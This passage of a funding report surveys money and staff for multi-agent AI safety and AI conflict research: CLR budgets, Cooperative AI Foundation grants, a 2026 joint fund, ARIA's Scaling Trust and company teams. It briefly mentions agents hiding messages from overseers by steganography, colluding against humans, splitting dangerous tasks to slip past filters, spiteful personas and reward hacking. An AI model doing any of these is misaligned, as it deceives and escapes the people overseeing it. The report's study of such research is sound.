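The first reason goes back at least to the center's plans for 2021, which named malevolence as a second focus area after conflict and included research on how AI systems might come to want to create suffering. That work went slowly in 2021 because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. The personas research returns to the same concern, now with experiments on language models. In summer 2026 the center decided to concentrate on malevolent personas in particular, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

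Departures probably contributed to the change of focus too, although the center does not give them as a reason. Clifton's conflict research group had seven members in late 2022, and only Anthony DiGiovanni and Maxime Riché were still on the staff in November 2026. The records do not show whether people left because the focus was changing or the focus changed because they had left.

The center also favoured personas in its plans for new money. In late 2025 it asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and keep a year's spending in reserve. It planned to spend the money on one to three empirical researchers for the personas work, a researcher to study when to intervene against s-risk, a community coordinator and computing power. None of the listed posts was for research on safe Pareto improvements. The center held a workshop on these in February 2026 and published a new agenda in April, but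 by the summer it described progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity" and said it planned to hire for the work.

### How much of the budget is AI conflict research?

The personas work can reasonably be counted as conflict research. In the example of the two companies at the start, both agents prefer drawing lots to fighting because each cares only about its own company's payoff. An agent that disliked a unit of gain for its rival more than it valued a unit for its own company would rather fight than draw lots at the odds in that example. Preventing malicious characters could therefore prevent conflicts that better bargaining would not. Some of the center's unpublished experiments test whether competitive games make models spiteful.

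Most of the published personas research does not concern interactions between AI systems. The experiments on emergent misalignment study how training changes a single model, and a malicious model could harm its own users without interacting with another AI system. Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting against reward hacking is also single-agent alignment work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page lists harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between them as separate concerns. A narrow count should therefore exclude the personas work, except for the experiments on spite.

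Only one of the six researchers, DiGiovanni, clearly works mainly on AI conflict, leading the research on safe Pareto improvements. The team page describes Riché as giving technical support to cooperative AI research, but the paper he led in 2026 belongs to the personas agenda. Paul Knott works on AI risk and broad strategy, and the other three study language models. The narrow count is therefore about one full-time equivalent, or two if Riché still spends most of his time on cooperation. One of the four affiliates also works partly on AI conflict, and one of the eight summer fellows in 2026 studied safe Pareto improvements.

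In late 2022, by comparison, seven of the center's nine researchers were in the conflict group. The next table divides the center's money according to these shares, assuming that overheads are proportional to the number of researchers. It applies seven-ninths to all the audited years and one-sixth, the share in November 2026, to the 2025 budget.

| Period | Whole budget | AI conflict only (estimate) |
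|---|---|---|
| July 2021–December 2022, spent | £1.72m | £1.3m |
| 2023, spent | £2.01m | £1.6m |
| 2024, spent | £2.36m | £1.8m |
| Total spent | £6.08m | £4.7m |
| 2025, planned | £1.50m | £0.25m |

The estimates are rough because members of the conflict group spent some of their time on general strategy, and the share may have been lower by 2024. Counting publications would not give a better split, because the center keeps much of its research private, partly out of concern that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. If Riché counts as a conflict researcher, the 2025 figure doubles to £0.5 million.

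The choice matters moderately up to 2024, when the narrow figure is about three-quarters of the whole budget, and much more afterwards. Counting the center's entire budget in both years shows funding for AI conflict research falling by about a third between 2024 and 2025, mostly because of cheaper premises. The narrow count shows it falling by more than four-fifths. Part of that fall may have happened in 2026, since the one-sixth share comes from a later staff list, but the drop from seven researchers to one or two does not depend on how the center divides its overheads.

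The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the experiments on spite, so adding its grants to the center's spending would count that money twice.

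## Who received grants, and how many donors stand behind them

The Cooperative AI Foundation's £74,344 grant for the experiments on spite is one of 17 research grants it has made public. It listed 12 of them in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. The table also includes the $3 million that Macroscopic Ventures promised directly to the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon.

The last column shows how each grant fits the narrow and broad counts, based on the foundation's description of the project. A grant is narrow if its stated aim is to understand or prevent harm from AI systems that interact. It is borderline if the project tests for behaviour that could cause such harm, and broad otherwise.

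| Recipient | Amount | Years | Subject | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Conitzer) | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Game theory for advanced AI agents | Narrow |
| Carnegie Mellon (same lab, direct from donor) | $3,000,000 | From 2021 | As above | Narrow |
| Oxford (Foerster, Schroeder de Witt) | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | Agents that learn alongside other learners | Broad |
| MIT (Hadfield-Menell) | $134,175 | 2023–2024 | Contest for cooperative agents | Broad |
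| University College London (Khan) | £10,000 | 2023 | Steering what other agents learn | Broad |
| Cornell (Halpern) | $123,682 | 2023–2025 | Defining and signalling intentions | Broad |
| Bonn (Barfuss) | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | When agents learn to cooperate unprompted | Broad |
| Washington and Berkeley (Jaques, Levine) | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation and deception by language models | Borderline |
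| Harvard (Gerstgrasser, Parkes) | $140,000 | 2024 | Agents that lead by committing first | Broad |
| Harvard (Procaccia) | $233,264 | 2024–2025 | One AI system serving a group of people | Broad |
| Stanford (Gerstenberg, Sadigh) | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge helping and hindering | Broad |
| Michigan (Chakraborty, Wellman) | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring how cooperative agents are | Borderline |
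| Washington (Kleiman-Weiner) | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | Norms among self-interested agents | Borderline |
| New York University (Vinitsky) | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Adapting quickly to new partners | Broad |
| Harvard (Doshi-Velez) | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators | Broad |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (Taylor) | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How models acquire goals such as spite | Narrow |
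| Uppsala (Hatz) | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 | Measuring coercive capabilities | Narrow |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | Interacting agents and international security | Narrow |

The foundation's 17 grants total about $3.7 million at the exchange rates of the time. The narrow grants make up about $0.7 million (19%), and including the borderline ones would raise the share to 48%.

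Most of the narrow figure is $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which Vincent Conitzer leads. The lab's stated purpose includes avoiding "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", but it pursues this through decision theory and game theory, much of which would belong in a broad count. Counting that money as broad would leave about $0.2 million, or 5%, in the narrow count. With the donor's direct gift included, the lab accounts for more than half of the money in the table.

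### University laboratories

All but two of the foundation's grants went to people at universities, and American universities received more than four-fifths of the money. Many of the recipients were already prominent in multi-agent research. In 2020, Critch named the groups of Conitzer and Joseph Halpern as the main university clusters in agent foundations, and both later received grants. Established researchers can start quickly and are a fairly safe choice, but they would probably have studied related questions anyway, so the grants may have added less research than their size suggests.

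The Oxford grant more clearly made a difference, because it let Jakob Foerster's new laboratory hire an initial postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, and grow faster. If the grant covered two full years, it came to about £83,000 a year. At that rate, $3.7 million would fund about 35 years of one researcher's work, or five full-time researchers throughout 2021 to 2027. The real number is uncertain because salaries differ and some grants also paid for travel, computing or, at MIT, a contest.

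### General support from other funders

The foundation's grants are for specific projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a few wealthy donors on grants, and its recommendations are almost entirely for general support, which an organisation may spend on anything it does. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Since 2021, the fund has recommended grants to several recipients with some connection to multi-agent safety.

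| Recipient | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2021, 2023, 2025, 2026 | $3,107,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2021, 2023 | $2,784,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | 2022–2026 | $2,299,000 |
| Foresight Institute | 2022, 2024–2026 | $1,126,000 |
| David Krueger's group at Cambridge | 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| Andrew Critch at Berkeley | 2021 | $898,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | 2021, 2022, 2025, 2026 | $314,000 |

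The totals exclude about $850,000 in extra sums that the fund has listed separately since 2025. No entry lists multi-agent safety as the purpose. Critch and Krueger wrote one of the 2020 texts that drew attention to the problem, but the fund supported their research in general. Recipients' names are also an unreliable guide to what they study. In 2026 the fund recommended $186,000 in general support for a "Conflict Superintelligence Institute", and the entry does not specify what kind of conflict the institute studies.

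The staff shares in the previous section allow an estimate of how much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant money paid for research on AI conflict. If it was seven-ninths of the grants from 2021 and 2023 and one-sixth of the later ones, the total is about $2.1 million, three times the Cooperative AI Foundation's narrow grants. A count of only the grants with a relevant label would miss this money.

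The Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute pass money on to other people, so what they receive is a poor measure of what they spend on this problem. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power for AI projects in both science and safety. The CLR Fund's awards are already included in the Center on Long-Term Risk's own spending. The center lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its institutional donors but gives no amounts.

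### One dollar, several announcements

Macroscopic supports the Carnegie Mellon lab both directly and through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which mentioned the two gifts together in an early announcement.

Suppose someone estimates the field's funding by adding up what was announced at the time:

- $15 million from the donor to the foundation
- $3 million from the donor to the lab
- $0.5 million from the foundation to the lab

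The sum is $18.5 million, but the donor had promised at most $18 million, because the foundation's grant came out of the $15 million. If the donor also counted the $3 million toward the $15 million, which might explain the gap in the foundation's accounts, only $15 million was new and the sum is $3.5 million too high. Adding only the last two figures correctly gives the amount promised to the lab, $3.5 million. A total should therefore cover either what donors gave or what researchers received.

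The lab's grant could also be counted again from the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts, which list £308,855 (about $393,000) for Carnegie Mellon in 2023. This is probably most of the original $500,000, not a new award. One grant can also look like two when sources list it in different currencies. The Oxford grant, for example, was $200,000 in the early announcement and £166,370 on the later list.

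The Center on Long-Term Risk also receives Macroscopic's money both directly and through the foundation. The foundation's £74,344 is a small part of the center's budget, so counting it twice changes little. But the grant is weak evidence that the center has found a new supporter, because most of the money probably came from Macroscopic, which already funded it.

### Depending on one donor

The money for nearly all the grants in the first table came from Macroscopic. Counting general support adds two more donors, Tallinn and, more recently, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also the main donor to Coefficient Giving, so two of the institutions on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of donors get some of their money from the same source. The center also receives money from individual donors and Community Foundation Ireland.

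The center seems less dependent on a single donor than the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gets almost all its income from Macroscopic. In 2023, when the center was short of money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,327,000 for it, about a third of the center's income that year.

If Macroscopic withdrew, the center, the Carnegie Mellon lab and the foundation could all lose support at once. Macroscopic had around $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to the EA Forum. Its profile on Impactpool, a jobs site, mentions up to $100 million a year in grants and investments, though that money also has to cover unrelated causes such as animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call run with Macroscopic, expects to allocate around $10 million to work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. That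 is nearly as much as Macroscopic's four-year commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Concentrated funding also affects which research gets done, because a researcher whose idea the foundation rejects has had few other places to apply for money earmarked for this work. The growth in funding since 2020 mostly reflects one donor's judgement, so it is weaker evidence of the problem's importance than the same sum from ten independent donors would be.

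Relying on a single committed donor made it possible to start a foundation and a laboratory within a few months, before the field had results to attract other donors. Others also had little reason to contribute while the foundation held more money than it could spend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) is the first large exception to this reliance on one donor, with awards expected in autumn 2026.

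### Three grants from 350 applications

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received a little over 350 applications for research grants across four deadlines. It funded three, fewer than 1%, for a total of £657,000. These were almost certainly the grants to Michigan, to Max Kleiman-Weiner at Washington and to Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard, which add up to £657,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The foundation was still waiting for revisions to two more proposals, together worth about £170,000. Funding both would have brought the total to only a little over half of the £1.57 million it was prepared to commit.

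According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, a large majority of applications were out of scope, and many of the others did not match the foundation's priorities. The foundation blamed its own communication. It had deliberately described the scope as inclusively as possible, which probably encouraged people to send work only loosely connected to cooperative AI. Some of the 350 applications were repeat attempts, because applicants often took feedback on a rejection as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had little chance.

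Poor fit cannot fully explain why so few applications were funded. If four in five were out of scope, about 70 remained, and the foundation funded roughly one in 23 of those. The standard it applied, the quality of the proposals, or both must also have contributed.

The foundation set a high standard. It accepted three proposals, one after a revision and two with conditions. It saw promising elements in several others and invited those applicants to resubmit, but none did. They may have found money elsewhere or decided that another attempt was not worth the time. The process discouraged resubmission, because everyone had to write a full proposal and most applicants received comments only with the final decision.

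A shortage of qualified people is harder to establish. The foundation also received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships that autumn, judged 30% of them, about 45, to be relevant and of high quality, and offered places to 16. Students were therefore interested, though a good prospective student does not need a research plan as developed as a professor's. The figures fit equally well with a field that had plenty of newcomers but few people ready to lead a project on exactly the questions the foundation wanted answered, and with a fellowship call that was clearer than the one for research grants.

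### What changed in 2025

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* requires each proposal to address at least one of its listed research areas. It gives highest priority to ways of evaluating how AI systems tend to behave and which capabilities they have that are relevant to cooperation. The call mostly excludes work on aligning one AI agent with one person, and it gives lower priority to problems in which all agents share a goal.

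Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages. The foundation then invited a small number to write a full version, gave them comments and let them revise it before the decision. It also added an early-career track that offered up to £100,000 for a year, and for these grants it considered how much the money would help the researcher's career. The foundation cut the number of rounds from four to two a year and gave its own staff more say in decisions. Outside advisers had previously held most of the decision-making power, but they were not always available and the same people did not sit in every round.

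Although the foundation could not find enough good proposals, it decided to reject more applications early. It expected to reject very few good ones by mistake, to save about 40% of the effort spent on the early stages, and to use the time saved to improve the best proposals. This makes sense if most of the promising ideas needed work, as the experience of 2024 suggests.

By 22 July 2025 the foundation had apparently made at least seven new grants that year, compared with three in all of 2024. It had published three of the seven, to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Uppsala and the Stockholm institute. The New York University grant, dated 2024–2025, was probably one of the two awaiting revision. The three published grants total only about £150,000, so the other four would have to average about £125,000 for the 2025 total to match that of 2024. That is plausible, because the foundation's median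 grant had been close to £150,000.

The results are encouraging on scope, since all three published grants fall within the narrow count, compared with only one of the 12 listed up to 2024. Uppsala's grant was the first from the early-career track, although its recipient, Sophia Hatz, was already an associate professor. There is weaker evidence that the foundation found many new researchers. One grant went to a center that the foundation's own donor already supported, and the Stockholm grant, for a scoping study aimed partly at diplomats, may not have come through the research call. Without the number of applications in 2025, it is impossible to tell whether the acceptance rate rose. The foundation also changed the scope, the process and the eligibility rules together, so a better result would not show which of them had been the problem.

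### What grant lists leave out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's lists cover research projects but not all the people it funds. In 2024 about a third of its grant spending fell outside research projects and went mostly to PhD fellowships. It also paid £54,544 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and £14,533 to PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes the MATS and PIBBSS grants separately. The foundation's support for students has since become less generous. *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend.

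The amounts on a list can also be wrong or incomplete. The foundation lists $123,682 for Halpern's project at Cornell, but its 2023 accounts record £194,277 for the university. At the exchange rate implied by the Harvard and Stanford grants in the same accounts, £194,277 is $247,364, exactly twice the listed amount. The list may show only one year of a two-year grant, or the accounts may include the grant twice.

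A list also describes what researchers planned when they received the money. Mia Taylor, whom the foundation names as the lead on the spite project, left the Center on Long-Term Risk in August 2025, soon after the grant appeared. The entry doesn't show who took over or how much of the plan went ahead. Charities' lists also leave out public money and research that companies pay for themselves. The British research agency ARIA publishes a list of *Funded projects* for its Scaling Trust programme, but a company that assigns its own staff to multi-agent safety has no grant to announce.

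## Calls for proposals and public research programmes

A call for proposals is an open invitation to apply for research money. The funder publishes the topics it will support, the grant size and a deadline. Reviewers compare the applications, and the funder agrees terms with the teams it chooses, then usually pays them in instalments.

The sum announced in a call for proposals is a maximum, and actual spending can be lower. The funder may not find enough proposals it wants to fund, as happened to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024. A winning team may also fail to agree a contract in time. In its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), ARIA gave winners six weeks to sign and warned that it might withdraw its offer after that.

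Later instalments of a grant can depend on progress. According to the guidelines in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time and does not promise the next year's money. A two-year award of $1 million on those terms may begin with only about $500,000 guaranteed.

### The joint fund of June 2026

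On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a joint $10 million fund for multi-agent safety, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The main reason for the timing, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), is that most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time, while millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with each other.

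The fund offers up to $300,000 for pilot studies and focused investigations, and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. At the cost per researcher estimated in the previous section, it would cover about 95 researcher-years, or 47 full-time researchers for two years. The actual number of researchers would be lower because experiments on large groups of advanced models need a lot of computing power.

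Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could take part only as partners, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage the award.

The call concerns agents that work for different principals. Most groups of agents today belong to a single company or user that can give them all orders or switch them off. If one firm owned both agents in the dispute between the two companies, it could tell them to stop. No one has this control over the agents of two rival firms, so the call excludes any solution that depends on it.

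The backers also wanted to fund work that markets would neglect, and reviewers had to consider whether commercial interests were likely to solve the problem anyway. A company loses money when its own agents spread errors to each other, so it has a reason to fix the fault. Nobody has the same responsibility for what happens between different companies' agents. This division of work is reasonable but leaves a gap. A company may have little reason to stop its agents from colluding with each other at the expense of outsiders, yet a remedy that relied on the company's control over its agents would still be out of scope.

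### Four research areas

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out a research agenda in four parts. The first is sandboxes and testbeds, controlled environments where researchers can watch many agents interact. Earlier experiments mostly used simple games or simulated social settings. The backers wanted agents built on the most capable models, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate, running for long periods. Such agents are expensive, so one suggested project is to train smaller models to imitate them and then check how closely they match. The agenda stresses this part most, because without shared testbeds researchers cannot easily compare results in the other three.

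The second part is the science of agent networks, the study of how a group's behaviour follows from its members' properties. A safety filter that checks each agent separately may miss a dangerous task that a group has split into harmless-looking pieces. Researchers might also look for sudden changes as a group grows, or for goals that a group pursues but none of its members has. Existing definitions of such goals are hard to use, partly because some require far more observations than anyone could make.

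The third part is agent infrastructure. Companies are quickly adopting shared protocols that let agents communicate, and these tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security. A protocol is difficult to replace once many companies use it, so the backers preferred to test and strengthen existing systems rather than pay for rival ones. Methods designed for people may fail with agents because agents are easy to copy. For example, an agent with a bad reputation could return under a new name, or one company could run a thousand copies that pose as independent traders.

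The fourth part, oversight and control, covers ways to detect and stop harm in groups of agents already in use. Projects might look for hidden messages between agents, trace a failure back to the agent that started it, or limit how fast agents can act. Speed limits and automatic halts are a response to accidents like the 2010 flash crash.

### What the call leaves out

Ten kinds of work were out of scope, including the alignment and security of individual agents, projects mainly meant to make agents more capable, and AI that helps people cooperate. The backers also excluded research on unequal access to agents, which they considered a separate agenda, and purely conceptual or policy work unless it had technical elements or a plausible route to implementation.

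These limits are much tighter than the Cooperative AI Foundation's remit. At least four of the foundation's 17 published grants would probably have been ineligible under the call: the projects on humanitarian negotiators, on one AI system serving a group, on how people judge helping and hindering, and on international security. These four received about $1 million of the $3.7 million. Most awards from the joint fund should therefore belong in a narrow count, though some infrastructure projects may be borderline.

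The call also excludes "toy systems", including classical games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend their results to realistic agents. Much of the older research on multi-agent learning used such games. The rule addresses a fair complaint that studying agents that choose between two moves may reveal little about agents that write messages, use tools and remember past dealings. But researchers have worked out many of the basic ideas about conflict using simple games like the one in the example of the two companies, which has two players and two moves.

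None of the four parts is devoted to AI conflict. The closest topic is commitment, which falls under infrastructure. The agenda mentions an old idea from game theory in which each side hands its decision to a program that the other side can read. Suppose both companies submit a program that draws lots if the other program is identical and fights otherwise. They then draw lots, and the first company gets 60 on average and the second gets 40. If either company switches to a program that always fights, the other company's program fights too, and the company that switched expects less than before (45 if it was the first, 25 if it was the second). The peaceful bargain therefore holds, provided the programs bind the companies to the result.

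The same technique can make a threat binding, so the agenda includes defences against delegates that make threats. Schmidt Sciences lists reducing such downside risks among its particular interests. There is room for technical work on safe Pareto improvements, but a mainly conceptual project of the kind the Center on Long-Term Risk has pursued would have needed experiments or a plan for implementation. A study that only changed how one agent behaves, or tested agents only in pairs, would not have qualified. The new money is therefore likely to help research on collusion, cascading failures and security more than research on bargaining.

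### Who is paying, and for what

The partners have not announced how much of the $10 million each is contributing. Schmidt Sciences manages the application process but is not necessarily the largest contributor. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the "specific party or parties" funding a project may add their own conditions to the award, which suggests that the partners fund projects separately or in combinations rather than from a shared pool. The same award could later appear on two funders' lists, so a count would have to match awards by project to avoid double counting.

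By early December 2026 the partners did not appear to have announced any recipients. Applications closed on 8 August and applicants were to hear the results in autumn, so some may already have private offers. Schmidt Sciences also has to verify the charitable status of foreign recipients, which can take up to 90 days for an institution new to the process. Until a list appears, the fund counts as a commitment of up to $10 million with no known awards or spending. The projects last one or two years, so even if they start promptly, most of the money will probably go out in 2027 and 2028.

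The five partners also made fewer than five independent judgements about the importance of the problem. Google DeepMind and Google.org belong to the same company, and the three papers that the call credits as its inspiration each came from a different partner. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers advanced AI that emerges from networks of less capable systems, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how interacting agents can fail, and ARIA's programme thesis proposes infrastructure for agents to make agreements.

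The people overlap as well. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, signed its announcement of the fund, and ARIA's thesis acknowledges his contributions. This is normal in a small field, and it may be how the partners came to work together. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA still spend their own money for their own reasons, so the fund is better evidence of wide interest than another gift from Macroscopic Ventures would have been.

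### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA is also running a much larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, with a budget of £49.8 million (about $65 million at $1.30 to the pound). It funds tools that let AI agents deal securely with strangers while respecting their users' wishes. ARIA published the first version of the programme's thesis in November 2025 and opened the first main call in February 2026. In between, it funded short exploratory projects, with grants of up to £20,000 each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

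ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the second version of the thesis, starts from the cost of finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. It gives the example of a patient who lets a researcher check a fact about the patient's health record without handing it over. ARIA divides the transaction into four steps. First, the patient's agent works out what the patient is willing to reveal. It then negotiates shared rules with the researcher's agent. Next, the two agents choose or design a security protocol to enforce those rules, perhaps using cryptography to prove the fact while hiding everything else. Finally, each agent reports back in a form that its user can check.

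The programme has three tracks. Tooling funds open-source agents and components, and Fundamental Research funds the theory behind them. The Arena is a competition that tests the work from both tracks against hostile opponents. The table compares ARIA's plans in early 2026 with the awards it has since made public.

| Part of the programme | Plan in early 2026 | Known awards |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | 4–6 teams at £200,000–£2m each | 7 projects, amounts not listed |
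| Fundamental Research | 3 centres at about £2m–£3m each and 4–12 teams at about £100,000–£300,000 each | 2 teams, amounts not listed |
| Building and running the Arena | About £10m over three years | 3 partners, amounts not listed |
| Arena prizes | £8m initially | None yet |

These plans add up to between £25.2 million, about half the budget, and £42.6 million. ARIA expects to spend some of the remainder on a call in mid-2027 to help companies adopt the tools, and on more funding for the most promising early projects.

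The first nine research and tooling teams received between £1.6 million and £20 million in total, if their grants stayed within the limits of the first call. ARIA chose more tooling projects than it had planned, but only two theory teams instead of the expected seven to 15. The balance could still change, because both tracks now accept applications continuously and ARIA makes new grants every quarter. ARIA's procurement forecast includes £10 million for a rolling call shared with Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes, but the forecast does not commit the agency to spend anything.

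The Arena has changed since ARIA first described it as a series of online contests in which agents would complete tasks together without breaking their security rules. In one possible contest, two agents would earn points for finding the entries their private lists share, and lose points if either learned anything else about the other's list. Other teams would try to make the agents break their rules. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a company to build the Arena, gave October 2026 as the launch date and proposed adding physical elements later.

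The Arena page of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now describes a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects to open it in early 2027.

### How much of Scaling Trust is safety research?

ARIA does not present the programme mainly as safety research. In its thesis, it says useful agents need alignment with their users, intelligence and the ability to coordinate. It leaves the first two to industry and argues that work on coordination can make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". Its measures of success include adoption by companies and a growing community of users. In February 2026 ARIA also dropped game theory from its main research areas in favour of work on agents that design their own security protocols. The programme's leaders have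 worked in related fields. According to the staff profiles on ARIA's *Scaling Trust* site, the programme director, Alex Obadia, co-founded a company that makes software for the Ethereum blockchain, and an external technical adviser, Nicola Greco, led a cryptography group.

Yet some of the tools address the two causes of conflict that Clifton took from the study of war. An agent that can bind itself to a future action can make a settlement credible, and one that can prove a fact without revealing other private information has less reason to bluff about its strength. ARIA lists credible commitments, and the ability to read and simulate another agent's code, among agents' advantages over people. In the two companies' dispute, such tools could prevent the fight even though nobody designed them to address AI conflict.

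They could also make other problems worse. ARIA's list of advantages includes steganography, in which agents hide the real content of their communication from anyone overseeing them. The joint fund, which ARIA also backs, invites research on detecting steganography. ARIA warns in its thesis that agents with a knowledge of cryptography might collude against humans, and it plans an independent committee to advise on safety in the Arena. The programme's safety value depends partly on whether methods for supervising agents keep up with the tools for private coordination.

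The seven tooling projects seem to be mostly infrastructure. One is a centre for cryptographic trust systems led by Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation. Another supplies manufacturing data that agents can use to check claims about the physical world, and a third automates the design of interaction protocols.

Three projects have a clearer link to safety. Tariq Elahi's project at Edinburgh studies the security of new protocols for groups of agents. The RDI Foundation's project tests how well agents can audit cryptographic protocols, and Amanda Prorok's project at Cambridge embeds watermarks in robots' movements. The two theory teams are investigating whether confidentiality can be built into AI systems and how a model might produce a checkable proof with each answer. Such a proof would also be useful when a single user works with a single AI system.

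All of this belongs in a broad count. Judging by their titles and short descriptions, none of the nine teams clearly qualifies for a narrow count, though the three with a link to safety are borderline. The Arena fits the narrow count better, because ARIA wants it to expose how groups of agents fail. Its contract and prizes come to about £18 million, or 36% of the programme's budget. That is a generous upper estimate of the safety share, because the contests also reward agents for being useful and some of the money will go to machinery, software and a website.

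### From one funder to several

The table lists money that funders have set aside specifically for this area or closely related work. It excludes general AI safety calls, in which multi-agent projects compete with projects on every other topic.

| Date | Source of the money | Sum | Status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Macroscopic Ventures, to the Cooperative AI Foundation | $15m | Commitment, paid in instalments | Broad |
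| 2021 | Macroscopic Ventures, to Carnegie Mellon | $3m | Commitment | Narrow, though much of the work is general game theory |
| 2021–2025 | Cooperative AI Foundation, 17 published grants | $3.7m | Awarded, out of the $15m | $0.7m narrow, the rest broad or borderline |
| 2025–2026 | ARIA, exploratory projects | Up to £20,000 each | Projects finished, total unknown | Broad |
| 2026 | ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | Budget; nine teams and three Arena partners chosen, amounts unknown | Broad |
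| 2026 | Five partners, joint fund | Up to $10m | Commitment, no known awards | Mostly narrow |

Until 2025 almost all the dedicated money came from Macroscopic Ventures. By 2026 ARIA, a British public agency, had joined it, along with a science philanthropy and Google. The two large announcements of 2026, ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme and a $10 million joint fund, add up to about $75 million, four times what Macroscopic promised in 2021. Most of that is for infrastructure, however, and the total may count some money twice. Google DeepMind describes the joint fund as advancing Scaling Trust, so ARIA's share of the fund could come out of the programme's £49.8 million.

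On a narrow count, funding for multi-agent safety has increased by at most about $10 million, plus whatever part of the Arena one includes. Of the sums in the table, only the Cooperative AI Foundation's $3.7 million consists entirely of awards with a named recipient and a published amount.

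## Multi-agent safety teams inside AI companies

AI companies do not publish research budgets by topic, so the sums above exclude their in-house research. Outsiders have to estimate the scale of this work from team pages, job adverts, paper bylines, public statements by staff, and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model.

### What can stand in for a budget

A team page can give an exact headcount, but it goes out of date and may not cover everything the members study. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, to work on topics such as jailbreaks and monitoring. The announcement did not mention interacting agents, but one of the ten was Erik Jones, and a researcher of that name published a paper on safety in teams of agents in November 2026.

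Several job adverts can be for posts on the same team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* adverts, for example, give the same team description. OpenAI's advert for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* on a team called Agent Robustness and Control has closed, which could mean that the company filled the post or reorganised the team.

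Authorship proves that somebody did the work, but not how long it took. Author lists can include managers who spent only a few hours on it, and companies publish some research without naming authors. System cards cover only the tests a company chose to report, and an outside firm may have designed those tests. Statements by staff can show that a team exists, but they rarely give its size, and the speaker may be recruiting or promoting the company.

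### Google DeepMind

Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2020 cooperative AI paper while at DeepMind, later helped Alexander Vezhnevets and others develop Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of language-model agents. Each agent describes in words what it is trying to do, and a "game master" decides what happens next. DeepMind released version 2.0 in August 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has used the library for a contest. Researchers can use Concordia to study failures of cooperation, but also for social science unrelated to safety, so its developers belong in the broad count.

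The company's clearest statement on multi-agent safety is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five of its researchers. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not generally intelligent on their own. For example, one agent could produce a financial report by asking a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, even if none of the four could write the report alone. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one very capable model, and shared protocols let them easily find each other and delegate tasks. A large enough network could therefore become generally capable without anyone intending it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

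Most safety methods would miss this because developers apply them to one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The market rules are the most original of these and build on an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). Agents would trade inside a partly closed environment with monitored connections to the outside world. They would have identities tied to legal owners, post deposits that they lose if they cause harm, and stop automatically when activity looks dangerous.

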